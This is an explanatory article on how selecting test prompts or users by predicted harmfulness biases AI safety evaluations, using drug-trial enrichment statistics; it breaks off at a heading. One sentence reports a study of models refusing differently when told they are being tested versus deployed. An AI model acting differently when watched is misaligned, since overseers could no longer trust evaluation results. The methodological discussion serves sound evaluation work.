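# Selecting test prompts or users by predicted response in AI safety evaluations, and the selection bias it causes

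## What does it mean to choose test prompts or users by predicted response?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system causes harm, and how often. Usually, an evaluator gives a language model a set of prompts and asks a judge (a person or another model) to decide which outputs are harmful. Some evaluations instead track the mood or beliefs of volunteers who talk to a chatbot for a few weeks. A popular chatbot receives far more prompts than any judge could read, so the evaluator tests a few and draws a conclusion about the rest.

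Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary use, so an evaluator who picks prompts at random may read hundreds of harmless answers before finding a harmful one. Evaluators therefore tend to pick prompts, or recruit users, that they expect to elicit harmful outputs. Medical researchers do the same with patients and call it *enrichment*. Selecting prompts or users this way makes harm much easier to find, but it also makes harm look more common than it is, sometimes by a large factor.

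*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists deployment and safeguards among the decisions that safety evaluations inform. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic distinguishes safety evaluations from capability tests because they measure a propensity, meaning how readily the model contributes to harm when given some input. A model therefore has no single rate of harmful output, because the rate depends on the set of prompts used.

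### The sample and the target population

The *target population* is the full set of prompts or users that a claim covers, for example all traffic to a deployed chatbot. *Prevalence* is the share of outputs, conversations or users in that population that show the harm. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) fit evaluations into one template, in which an evaluator measures the amount of some concept in instances from a population. They argue that a vaguely defined population deserves as much attention as a vaguely defined concept, such as stereotyping. Critics of AI evaluations have mostly focused on vague concepts.

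Even "our traffic" needs a definition. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They left out enterprise customers, employees, temporary chats, traffic from outside software and any conversation with an attached file, and kept only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They acknowledge that their rates best describe this subset of traffic.

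An inference from the tested cases to the population can fail. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One succeeds in 65% of attempts and the other in 40%. The gap accurately describes those attempts, but the claim that one jailbreak is better also covers attempts nobody made, so it needs an argument that the tested attempts represent the rest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, made a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), saying it is very hard to make sure that we can learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

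### One million prompts, three aims

Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, which are the target population. The harm in question is dangerous advice about medicines. Before testing, a program reads each prompt and flags the 5% that look most likely to get a harmful answer. Model A then answers all one million prompts once.

| Part of the target population | Prompts | Model A's rate of harmful output | Harmful outputs |
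|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 950,000 | 0.02% | 190 |
| Whole population | 1,000,000 | 0.219% | 2,190 |

An evaluator who tests only flagged prompts will measure a rate of about 4%, roughly 18 times the true prevalence of 0.219%. The judge made no mistakes, and 4% is correct for flagged prompts. The discrepancy matters if the evaluator wanted the overall prevalence.

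Sometimes the aim is just to find a failure. A developer about to release model A asks whether it ever gives dangerous advice on doses, and one bad answer settles the matter. With 100 random prompts from the million, the chance of meeting at least one harmful output is about 20%. With 100 flagged prompts it is about 98%. How the evaluator came by the bad answer has no bearing on whether it is bad. (A clean result is weaker evidence, since 190 of the harmful outputs lie outside the reach of any flagged-only test.)

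A developer may instead want to compare two models. Suppose a retrained version of model A gives dangerous advice on 2% of flagged prompts and 0.01% of unflagged ones. If the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 flagged prompts, the evaluator can expect about 40 bad answers from the old version and 20 from the new one. On 1,000 random prompts, the expected counts are about two and one, and a gap of one bad answer could easily be luck. The flagged sample is unrepresentative, but it is the same for both versions and favours neither as long as the flagging did not depend on either version's answers.

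The flagged comparison still holds only for flagged prompts. If retraining had instead raised the unflagged rate to 0.15%, the new version would produce 1,000 harmful outputs on flagged prompts and 1,425 on the others. The total of 2,425 would be higher than before, so the new version would be less safe across all traffic, even though it would still produce half as many harmful outputs as its predecessor on flagged prompts.

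If a health regulator asks what share of the chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice, the selected sample greatly overstates the prevalence. Its 4% rate implies 40,000 bad answers per million prompts, when there are 2,190. The 2024 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues describes a similar case. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, has shown that an imaginary search engine can produce stereotyping answers, and the product team wants to know how often it does so. The team needs queries from typical use, because a sample from the red teaming would be likely to "vastly overestimate the prevalence".

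In practice, testers mix finding failures with measuring how often they occur. Red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings about weaknesses, but testers increasingly also report how often their attacks succeed, which can lead readers to treat a search for failures as a measurement. According to Williams and colleagues, the industry generally builds pre-release test suites from prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial, and uses them both to stress-test a model and to help judge how often it will misbehave after release.

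### Power, sampling error and selection bias

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose an evaluator compares model A with its retrained version and, by the usual convention, counts a gap as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. Power is then about 75% with 1,000 flagged prompts per version, but under 10% with 1,000 random prompts per version. An evaluator who sees no difference with the random prompts has therefore learned almost nothing.

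*Sampling error* is the part of a result that depends on which cases happened to be sampled. If evaluators repeatedly test model A on fresh batches of 1,000 flagged prompts, they will mostly get rates between 2.8% and 5.2%. Batches of 10,000 narrow the range to roughly 3.6% to 4.4%.

*Selection bias* is the systematic gap between the rate in a selected sample and the rate in the target population. Here the gap is 4% minus 0.219%, or nearly 3.8 percentage points. Testing more flagged prompts reduces the uncertainty around 4% but does not shrink the gap. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. This is good advice about sampling error, but a reader could still mistake a narrow interval around 4% for an estimate of the rate across all traffic.

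NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark and its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty is larger for the wider universe because the choice of questions also involves chance, so two models that clearly differ on the fixed set may not clearly differ beyond it. But what the wider universe covers depends on what counts as "similar". The questions most similar to a set of flagged prompts are other flagged prompts, so even a correct interval for the wider universe may provide no information about the unflagged 95%.

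The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Write *f* for the flagged share of the population, *h* for the harmful rate on flagged prompts and *u* for the rate on unflagged ones. Prevalence is then *fh* + (1 − *f*)*u*, and a flagged-only test overstates it by the factor

*h* / [*fh* + (1 − *f*)*u*] = 1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(*u*/*h*)].

In the example *u*/*h* is 0.005, so the factor is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005), or about 18.3. The factor would be 1 if the flagging were worthless (*u* = *h*), and would reach its maximum of 1/*f*, or 20, if no harm remained among unflagged prompts (*u* = 0). So an evaluator who improves the flagging while keeping the flagged share at 5% will find failures faster but get a more misleading rate.

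### What does the predicting

The *predictor* is whatever the evaluator uses to guess how a prompt or user will respond. One common form is a harm classifier, a program that labels text as probably harmful or probably not. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that runs at Anthropic. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Anthropic built it to catch misuse, but an evaluator could use the same flags to pick conversations for a test.

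When harm is rare, a 1% false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 2,190 conversations in a million are harmful. A classifier with those error rates would flag about 1,700 of them along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The other 480 or so harmful conversations would go unflagged, and a test that uses only flagged conversations would miss them.

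Earlier failures can also serve as the predictor. OpenAI's *challenging prompts* are production conversations on which previous models responded badly, used in the expectation that a new model will fail in similar ways. Expert judgement is a looser predictor. Anthropic recommends that psychologists, biologists and political scientists help identify realistic situations to test, as Business Standard reports. An expert who picks a scenario because it seems likely to go wrong is predicting a response, but usually keeps no record of the scenarios passed over. The evaluator may therefore have no value for the flagged share *f* in the formula, which they could count if they used a classifier.

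In studies of people, the predictor is often a questionnaire. Researchers who worry that a chatbot deepens loneliness might give volunteers a loneliness scale and enrol only those who score above a cut-off. This is tempting because chatbot users vary widely, and variation among participants can hide a real effect in a small study. Campbell, Gilron and colleagues (2019) describe this problem for painkiller trials in *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials*, noting that typical patients have a mixture of pain types, psychological factors and other illnesses.

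### Likely to be harmed, or likely to show a difference

The word "enrichment" comes from drug trials. *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it as using a patient characteristic, in advance, to select a study population in which a drug's effect is easier to detect than among unselected patients. The guidance is mainly about whether drugs work, but FDA says similar strategies can also be used in safety assessments. The guidance also distinguishes two reasons for choosing a patient.

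*Prognostic enrichment* selects cases where the bad outcome is likely whichever model or condition the evaluator tests, such as high-risk patients in a drug trial. A drug that halves mortality lowers it from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk one. The absolute difference is ten times as large in the high-risk group, so a trial there needs fewer patients. *Predictive enrichment* selects cases where the difference between models or conditions should be large. For example, trastuzumab targets HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. Researchers test the drug in patients with those tumours because other patients are unlikely to respond.

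An evaluator comparing model A with its retrained version could make a prognostic selection by choosing questions about mixing medicines, on which both versions often go wrong. If the retraining had targeted role-play, where a user asks the model to answer as a fictional doctor, the evaluator could make a predictive selection by choosing role-play prompts, because the two versions should differ most there.

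A trial with users might give half the volunteers a chatbot with a warm personality and the other half a neutral one, then count how many in each group are severely lonely a month later. Recruiting people who are already very lonely is prognostic, since many of them will still be lonely whichever chatbot they get. Recruiting people who say they grow attached to chatbots easily is predictive, because the warm personality should affect them more.

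One trait can be both prognostic and predictive. The FDA guidance describes a trial of the heart drug enalapril in 253 very ill patients, in which 44% of the placebo group died within six months. Because the death rate was so high, the researchers could show a survival benefit in a small trial, as expected with prognostic enrichment. Later studies in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000 people. But the drug also cut deaths by a larger proportion in the sicker patients, which suggested that severity was predictive too. Loneliness could well be both prognostic and predictive, but researchers could not tell from a trial that enrolled only lonely people, because they would have nobody else to compare them with.

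## When does selection make a harmful effect easier to detect?

Selection helps when it increases the difference between two models more than it increases the noise. Before testing, an evaluator can put both quantities into a standard formula to calculate how many prompts a comparison needs.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose an evaluator compares model A with a competitor, model B. Each model answers *n* prompts, and a judge labels every answer harmful or harmless. The biostatistician Richard Simon, in *Design of Clinical Trials for Development of Molecularly Targeted Drugs*, gives the number needed per model as

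*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' true rates of harmful output on the kind of prompt tested. The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the evaluator will tolerate, and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% test. The value of *z*₂ depends on the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80%. Together they make the first factor about 7.85. The *p*(1 − *p*) terms are variances, which measure how much chance affects the count of harmful answers. A variance is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as harm becomes very rare or nearly certain. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of prompts needed if the variances stay the same.

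Suppose models A and B both produce harmful output on 0.02% of unflagged prompts, but on flagged prompts A's rate is 4% and B's is 2%. On flagged prompts, the two models' variances add up to 0.058 and the squared difference between their rates is 0.0004, so the evaluator needs about 1,140 prompts per model to detect the difference. Across the whole population, the rates are 0.219% for A and 0.119% for B, and the evaluator needs about 26,500 random prompts per model to detect the difference as reliably.

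Researchers who study chatbots use the same arithmetic to plan their studies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives 796 observations per condition as the sample needed to tell a 50% rate from a 57% rate. Safety tests often have far fewer prompts than they need. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports that telling a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520. None of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit reached 80% power.

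The formula treats the two models' results as independent, as if each model had its own prompts. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts and can then use a paired test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses one, McNemar's test, to compare how often models refuse requests when told that they are being tested and when told that they are deployed. The test counts only prompts whose two labels differ, because the others give no information about the difference. Flagged prompts supply more of these. If A and B fail independently within each group, their labels will differ on about 58 of every 1,000 flagged prompts but on only about three of every 1,000 random ones.

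### Simon and Maitournam's ratio

In 2004 Simon and a colleague, Aboubakar Maitournam, published a shortcut for comparing an enriched trial with an untargeted one, meaning a trial that takes all comers. Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen (2017), in *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III*, reproduce it in a review of trial designs:

untargeted sample / enriched sample ≈ [*D*₊ / (*f* *D*₊ + (1 − *f*) *D*₋)]².

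As before, *f* is the flagged share of the population. *D*₊ is the difference between the two treatments (or models) in flagged cases, and *D*₋ is the difference in unflagged cases. The denominator is the average difference across the whole population, so the fraction measures how much the unflagged cases dilute the effect.

If the treatments differ only in flagged cases, *D*₋ is zero and the ratio becomes 1/*f*². With a quarter of patients flagged, an untargeted trial then needs 16 times as many people as a targeted one. The gain from targeting is much smaller if the drug also helps unflagged patients. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* (Simon, 2013) gives a ratio of only 2.56 when the drug works half as well in unflagged patients and a quarter of patients are flagged.

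In cancer trials, enrolling only the patients likely to respond can greatly reduce the number needed to detect an effect. The first worked example in *Re-Examination of Study Designs for Early Clinical Trials of Molecularly Targeted Drugs* (Simon, 2007) is trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that targets HER2. With 234 patients per arm, a trial restricted to patients with the marker had 90% power to detect a rise in one-year survival from 67% to 80.5%. If the trial had enrolled everyone and the drug had helped only the quarter with the marker, it would have needed 4,025 patients per arm. The second example is gefitinib, a lung cancer drug. If it helps only the 10% of patients with a particular mutation, a targeted trial needs 138 patients per arm, while an untargeted trial needs 12,806. Two untargeted trials of gefitinib with 2,130 patients had already come out negative.

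These ratios, about 17 and 93, are close to the 16 and 100 that 1/*f*² predicts. For models A and B, the shortcut's estimate is far too high. With 5% of prompts flagged, 1/*f*² is 400, which would mean 456,000 random prompts per model. The full formula gives 26,500, about 23 times the enriched sample.

The shortcut goes wrong because it assumes the variances are about the same in both designs. This is roughly true in the trastuzumab case, since survival is common whoever enrols. For the rare harm, moving from flagged prompts to random ones makes the gap 20 times narrower, which alone would multiply the required sample by 400, but it also makes the variance about 17 times smaller, which cancels most of that increase. In general, when harm is rare and nearly all of it falls on flagged prompts, the variance shrinks in proportion to *f* and cancels one of the two factors of *f*, so the gain from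 selection is close to 1/*f*, or 20 here. The actual gain is slightly higher, at 23, because the few harmful outputs on unflagged prompts add noise without adding to the gap.

Counting harmful outputs gives the same result more simply. The enriched test produces about 68 across both models, and the random test about 90. A comparison of rare harms needs a certain number of harmful outputs, and flagged prompts produce them at roughly 18 times the rate.

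Studies of users can come closer to 1/*f*² because they often measure a score instead of a rare event. For scores, Antoniou and colleagues give the number per arm as 2*σ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² divided by the squared difference in means, where *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose a warm chatbot personality raises loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations among the loneliest quarter of users and has no effect on anyone else. A trial of only the loneliest quarter needs about 175 people per arm, while a trial of all users needs about 2,800 because the average effect is only 0.075 standard deviations. This assumes that scores vary as much among lonely users as among users generally, and that lonely users do react more strongly.

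### The cost of screening

To estimate how many prompts an evaluator must screen, Antoniou and colleagues divide the number of flagged prompts needed by the share of prompts that get flagged. If about 5% are flagged, finding 1,140 requires screening about 22,800. That is only about 14% fewer than the 26,500 random prompts that would be enough without screening.

So the saving lies in generating and judging fewer answers. Take the cost of one judged answer as 1 and suppose each model gets its own prompts. The random test costs 26,500 per model. If screening a prompt costs a tenth as much as a judged answer, the enriched test costs about 3,400. If screening costs the same as a judged answer, the total is about 23,900 and the saving is only 10%. Once screening costs about 1.1 times as much as a judged answer, selection loses money. (An evaluator who gives both models the same flagged prompts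 pays for only one round of screening, which doubles the break-even price.)

Whether screening is cheap depends on the test. Running a small classifier on a prompt can cost far less than generating a long conversation and having a doctor judge it. But if an expert picks the prompts by hand and a program scores short answers, screening may cost more than the rest of the test.

In clinical trials with common outcomes, enrichment reduces the number of people screened as well as the number enrolled if unflagged patients get no benefit (*D*₋ = 0). If 25% of patients are flagged, the untargeted trial would then enrol four times as many people as the enriched trial would screen. But if unflagged patients get half the benefit that flagged patients do, the enriched trial has to screen more than one and a half times as many people as the untargeted trial would enrol.

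In *Theranostics approach in drug development*, Wang, Fotenos and colleagues at the FDA (2022) calculate how much smaller a trial can be if it enrolls only flagged patients. The saving is 1 − [*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*]², where *f* is the fraction of patients flagged and *p* is the effect in unflagged patients as a fraction of the effect in flagged ones. This formula expresses the Simon and Maitournam ratio as a percentage saving. With *p* at zero, selection saves 75% of the sample when half the patients are flagged but only 19% when nine in ten are. They suggest comparing that saving with the cost of screening to judge whether selection is worthwhile. Selecting prompts with a harm classifier would likewise save little if the classifier flagged most of them.

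### When selection finds nothing or lowers power

The saving in the running example depends on where the two models differ. Consider a model C that, like model A, gives harmful answers to 4% of flagged prompts, but also gives them to 0.15% of unflagged prompts, compared with 0.02% for A. Over a million prompts, C produces 3,425 harmful outputs and A produces 2,190. On flagged prompts *D*₊ is zero, so an enriched test will show a difference only by chance, about one time in twenty, however many flagged prompts the evaluator adds. Detecting the overall difference with 80% power would take about 28,800 random prompts per model.

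Retraining can cause such a change, as in the earlier example, and an evaluator can catch it only by also testing some unflagged prompts.

Selection can also raise the rate of harm without widening the gap between models, which lowers power. The table gives the number of prompts per model needed for 80% power under three assumptions about the effect of selection.

| Rates of harmful output in the two models | Gap | Prompts per model |
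|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% (before selection) | 1 point | about 2,300 |
| 20% and 40% (selection multiplies both rates) | 20 points | about 80 |
| 40% and 41% (selection adds 39 points to both) | 1 point | about 37,800 |

Both selected samples contain many harmful outputs, but detecting the effect takes more than 400 times as many prompts in one as in the other. Selection brings the usual benefit of prognostic enrichment if it multiplies both rates of harmful output. If it adds the same amount to both, the extra harmful outputs add noise without changing the difference between the rates.

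With language models, selection could plausibly add the same amount to both versions' harm rates. Suppose the flagged set contains many questions on which the judge marks any substantive answer as harmful, and a few role-play prompts on which the two versions behave differently. Both versions will score badly on the questions, which will obscure the difference on the role-play prompts. A high rate of harm therefore does not show that a set of prompts is good for comparing models. An evaluator would have to run both versions on a small pilot sample and compare their rates.

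Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming procedure elicits harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts that elicit harmful answers 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time from a safe one, an evaluator would need roughly 4,400 clean answers to learn as much. But if the procedure also succeeds against 90% of safe models, a failure is no evidence either way. Published attack success rates usually don't include the rate for safe models.

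### Floors and ceilings

A model's failure rate on a set of prompts has little room to fall if it is already near zero, and little room to rise if it is near 100%. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) has examples near both ends. It gave five models the same 300 seed prompts in a baseline form and six altered forms, and tested whether the alterations changed how often each model complied with harmful requests. Gemma 2 9B's compliance dropped clearly, from 12% of the baseline prompts to 0.33% of one altered set. Two Llama models complied with at most 3.33% of the baseline prompts, and none of their changes was statistically significant.

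For the Llama models, no decrease could have been statistically significant. A rate of 3.33% is ten prompts out of 300. If all ten had turned harmless and no others had changed, the paired test would have given a p-value of about 0.002. The evaluation corrected for its 30 comparisons, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Harder prompts, on which the Llama models failed more often, would have made it possible to detect an improvement.

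Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the baseline prompts, so its compliance rate could rise by at most nine points. One altered set of prompts raised it to 98.67%, a significant increase. On that set, an even more compliant model could have scored at most 1.33 points higher.

Such crowding increases the number of prompts needed to detect a change. Suppose a new version doubles the odds of a harmful answer (the ratio of harmful answers to harmless ones). If the old version fails on 4% of prompts, an evaluator needs about 630 prompts per model to detect the change. If it fails on half of them, about 130 are enough. If it fails on 98%, the new version will fail on 99%, and the evaluator needs about 2,400. Under this assumption, prompts of medium difficulty separate models best. Item response theory, a branch of test design, uses the same idea to choose questions.

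### Errors by the predictor

So far, the rates of harm in the flagged group have been fixed, however accurate the predictor. But a predictor can miss risky prompts or flag harmless ones, and these errors have different effects. Suppose 5% of prompts are truly risky, with A and B producing harm on them at the rates given above for flagged prompts, and the rest are nearly harmless. If a predictor misses half the risky prompts but flags none of the others, every flagged prompt is still risky. The evaluator needs the same 1,140 prompts per model, but has to screen about 45,600 to find them.

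False alarms dilute the sample with harmless prompts. Suppose the predictor catches 90% of risky prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 14% of all prompts, and fewer than a third of those will be risky. The gap between the models on flagged prompts drops from 2 percentage points to about 0.64. The evaluator now needs about 3,700 flagged prompts per model and must screen about 26,200 to find them. This still requires only a seventh as many judged answers as random sampling, but it no longer reduces the number of prompts collected. Simon extends the ratio to imperfect tests in the same way. When a tenth of patients can respond to a drug and the test is 90% accurate in both directions, half of those who test positive cannot respond, and the gain falls from 100-fold to 25-fold.

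Real predictors can be worse than this. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open-weight models answer 6,000 prompts from four public collections. The collections labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% of the 6,000 drew a harmful answer from any of the models. Some of the labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for something harmful. Even if every prompt that drew a harmful answer had been labelled malicious, selecting on that label would only roughly double the share of prompts that draw one.

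Mishra and colleagues also tested classifiers that saw only the prompt. Across all models, 3.6% of the answers in the test set were harmful. Without further training, Llama Guard 3 flagged about half the cases, but only 5.2% of those led to harmful answers, so it barely enriched the sample. Training on the researchers' own labels greatly improved most of the classifiers. The best trained classifier that saw only prompts flagged under 5% of cases and caught 61% of the harmful ones. Of the cases it flagged, 48% were harmful, about 13 times the rate in the whole test set. But the training labels came from the same seven models, so the result does not show how well the classifier would work for a new model.

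A predictor trained to recognise generally dangerous prompts may not do as well when the goal is to compare two models. The comparison depends on prompts where one model fails and the other does not, and the predictor is not trained specifically to find those. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one model fail, 159 did so for exactly one model and only 18 for all seven. Those 18 would contribute nothing to a paired comparison of any two of these models, since both would get the same label.

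### A simulated trial in multiple sclerosis

Medical researchers have tried more directly to predict who will show a difference. In *Estimating individual treatment effect on disability progression in multiple sclerosis*, Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues (2022) trained a deep-learning model on data from earlier drug trials. For each patient, the model predicted how fast disability would progress on the drug and on placebo. The predicted benefit was the difference between the two. The researchers then applied the model to 297 patients held out of training, who had primary progressive multiple sclerosis and had received either placebo or antibodies that target certain immune cells.

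Falet and colleagues ranked the 297 patients by predicted benefit, measured the drug's apparent effect in the top part of the ranking, and calculated how many such patients a two-year trial would need for 80% power. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate at which treated patients got worse divided by the rate on placebo, so a figure below 1 favours the drug.

| Patients kept | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Patients to enrol | Patients to screen |
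|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 (0.48–1.15) | 1,374 | 1,374 |
| Top 60% | 0.59 (0.33–1.03) | 464 | 773 |
| Top 50% | 0.49 (0.27–0.91) | 245 | 490 |
| Top 40% | 0.51 (0.26–0.98) | 251 | 628 |
| Top 30% | 0.36 (0.17–0.79) | 111 | 370 |

Dropping the 40% of patients least likely to respond cut the estimated trial size from 1,374 patients to 464, a factor of almost three. This is close to the factor of 2.8 that Simon and Maitournam's ratio gives if the drug does nothing for the patients dropped. At this cut-off, the selection was predictive rather than prognostic. The share of patients who got worse within two years stayed at about 30% on placebo after selection, but fell from 24% to 21% among treated patients.

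Nobody ran the smaller trial, however. The 464 was calculated from a few hundred old records, and the calculation treats a hazard ratio of 0.59 as exact, although the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.03 and so includes 1, which would mean no effect. The number of events a trial needs depends on the squared logarithm of the hazard ratio. If the true value were 0.9, well inside the interval, the trial would need about 25 times as many events. The estimates are also uneven, as one would expect from small groups, with the top 40% needing slightly more patients than the top 50%. The same 297 patients supplied every row of the table, so the cut-off that looks best to a planner probably looks best partly by chance.

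A simpler model that predicted only how fast patients would get worse on placebo also ranked their responses fairly well. It scored 0.041 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.057 for the full model. For this disease, prognostic selection gave much of the benefit of predictive selection. It is unknown whether the same holds for prompts.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these power gains on safety prompts. To run one, a researcher could take two models whose difference on a large random sample is already known, draw many small flagged and random samples, and count how often each kind of sample detects the difference. The data from Mishra and colleagues, which include seven models' answers to the same 6,000 prompts, would allow a first attempt, although the prompts come from a deliberate mixture of collections rather than a deployed chatbot's traffic.

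## How are enrichment designs set up and analysed?

An evaluator with a predictor must still decide whether to test any unflagged cases, and whether to select cases before the test or partway through it. Medical researchers have developed four main designs for studying patients, and the versions for prompts and models are analogies.

### Testing flagged cases only

In the simplest design, researchers run the predictor on every candidate and randomly assign only the flagged ones to a treatment or a control. The result estimates the treatment's effect in flagged candidates.

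*Use of chemotherapy plus a monoclonal antibody against HER2* (2001) describes an enrichment trial of trastuzumab in 469 women with metastatic breast cancer, all of whom had tumours that overproduced HER2. Median survival was 20.3 months with chemotherapy alone and 25.1 months with trastuzumab added. According to the FDA, trastuzumab would have added less than two months in an unselected group, which might not have justified its risk of heart damage.

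The equivalent for models A and B is the flagged-only comparison described earlier, which estimates the 2-percentage-point difference on flagged prompts. FDA warns that a trial that enrolls only flagged patients overstates a drug's effect in unselected patients, so it considers the share of patients flagged to be important information. The evaluator should likewise report that the classifier flagged 5% of prompts.

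FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding, generally reserves this design for cases where researchers don't need data on unflagged patients or can't feasibly collect that data. They may not need it if, for example, the drug works by binding to a protein that unflagged patients lack, because the drug is then unlikely to help those patients. Evaluators will rarely have such a strong reason to expect two language models to behave alike on unflagged prompts.

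### Testing whether the predictor works

The 2001 trial could not show that HER2 predicts who benefits from trastuzumab. Its result would have looked the same if the drug extended every patient's life by five months, whatever their HER2 level. To validate the predictor, researchers also need the drug's effect in unflagged patients. They can then use a test of *interaction*, which checks whether the effect differs between the groups:

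*z* = (*D*₊ − *D*₋) / √(SE₊² + SE₋²).

*D*₊ and *D*₋ are the estimated effects in flagged and unflagged cases, and the SEs are their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate typically varies by chance. If the true effects were equal, *z* would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Later trials of trastuzumab give estimates of both effects. *NSABP B-47/NRG Oncology Phase III Randomized Trial Comparing Adjuvant Chemotherapy*, by Fehrenbacher, Cecchini and colleagues, reports that adding trastuzumab to chemotherapy did not help women whose tumours had low HER2. Among the 3,270 women in the trial, the hazard ratio for disease-free survival was 0.98 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.24). In two earlier trials of women classed as HER2-positive, it was 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68). Putting the logarithms of these ratios into the formula gives a *z* of about 3.6, which would be very unlikely if HER2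 status made no difference to the drug's effect. The two groups were in separate trials with different lengths of follow-up, so this is weaker evidence than an interaction test within one trial.

An interaction test on a small subgroup can easily miss a real difference. One of the earlier trials, B-31, relied on local laboratories to measure HER2. A central laboratory later retested 1,787 tumours and found that 174 were negative. Trastuzumab seemed to help the women with these tumours at least as much as the others, and the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.47. This result helped motivate B-47, which found no benefit. The 174 patients in B-31 were too few for the test to show whether the drug worked equally well in both groups. Even with two groups of equal size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many cases as detecting the average effect.

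A validated predictor may also stop working when the treatment changes. According to *Hormone Receptor-Positive/HER2-Positive Breast Cancer*, patients with low HER2 did benefit from trastuzumab deruxtecan, a newer drug that links the antibody trastuzumab to a chemotherapy agent. Similarly, a classifier that finds the prompts on which models A and B differ may miss those on which B and its successor differ.

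Whether the effect differs between groups can also depend on how researchers express it. In the trial of warm and neutral chatbots, suppose each chatbot has 400 lonely users and 400 others. After a month, 160 of the lonely users with the warm chatbot are severely lonely, compared with 100 with the neutral one. Among the other users, the counts are 16 and 10. The warm chatbot raises the rate of severe loneliness by 15 percentage points in the lonely group and 1.5 points in the other, and an interaction test on these differences gives a *z* of about 3.9. But it multiplies the rate by 1.6 in both groups, so a test on the ratios shows no interaction.

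Loneliness in this example is prognostic rather than predictive under the FDA's definitions, because it increases the absolute difference but not the relative effect. Researchers should therefore choose between the absolute and relative scales before they see the results. The ratio is hard to estimate for prompts because models A and B produce only one harmful output per 5,000 unflagged prompts.

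### Testing both groups as strata

In a stratified design, researchers classify every patient as flagged or unflagged, then randomly assign patients within each group to treatment or control. The FDA suggests making the flagged group large enough to detect the expected effect and setting the size of the unflagged group separately. It encourages researchers to include some unflagged patients in most trials, especially when they are unsure where the cut-off should be.

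Testing both flagged and unflagged prompts lets researchers estimate the effect in each group and test whether it differs between them (an interaction test). They can also estimate the effect in the whole population by weighting each group by its true share. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B on 1,140 flagged and 1,140 unflagged prompts. Pooling the answers without weights would give model A a harm rate of about 2%, roughly nine times its true rate.

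Testing this many unflagged prompts can reveal a high rate of harmful answers but can't rule out a low one. If model A gives no harmful answers to the 1,140 unflagged prompts, its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.26%. That would mean about 2,500 harmful answers to the 950,000 unflagged prompts in the population. Model C, which gives harmful answers to 0.15% of unflagged prompts, has an 18% chance of passing this part of the test without giving any.

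The flag must also depend only on facts that the treatment could not have changed. In antibiotic trials, doctors often start treatment before they know which organism a patient has. FDA still lets researchers limit the main analysis to patients with the targeted organism, because the infection was there before treatment. A classifier that reads the model's answers in the test conversations does not meet this condition, because it might flag different prompts for A and B, and its flags would partly reflect the outcome. A classifier that sees only the prompt avoids this problem.

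### Narrowing at an interim look

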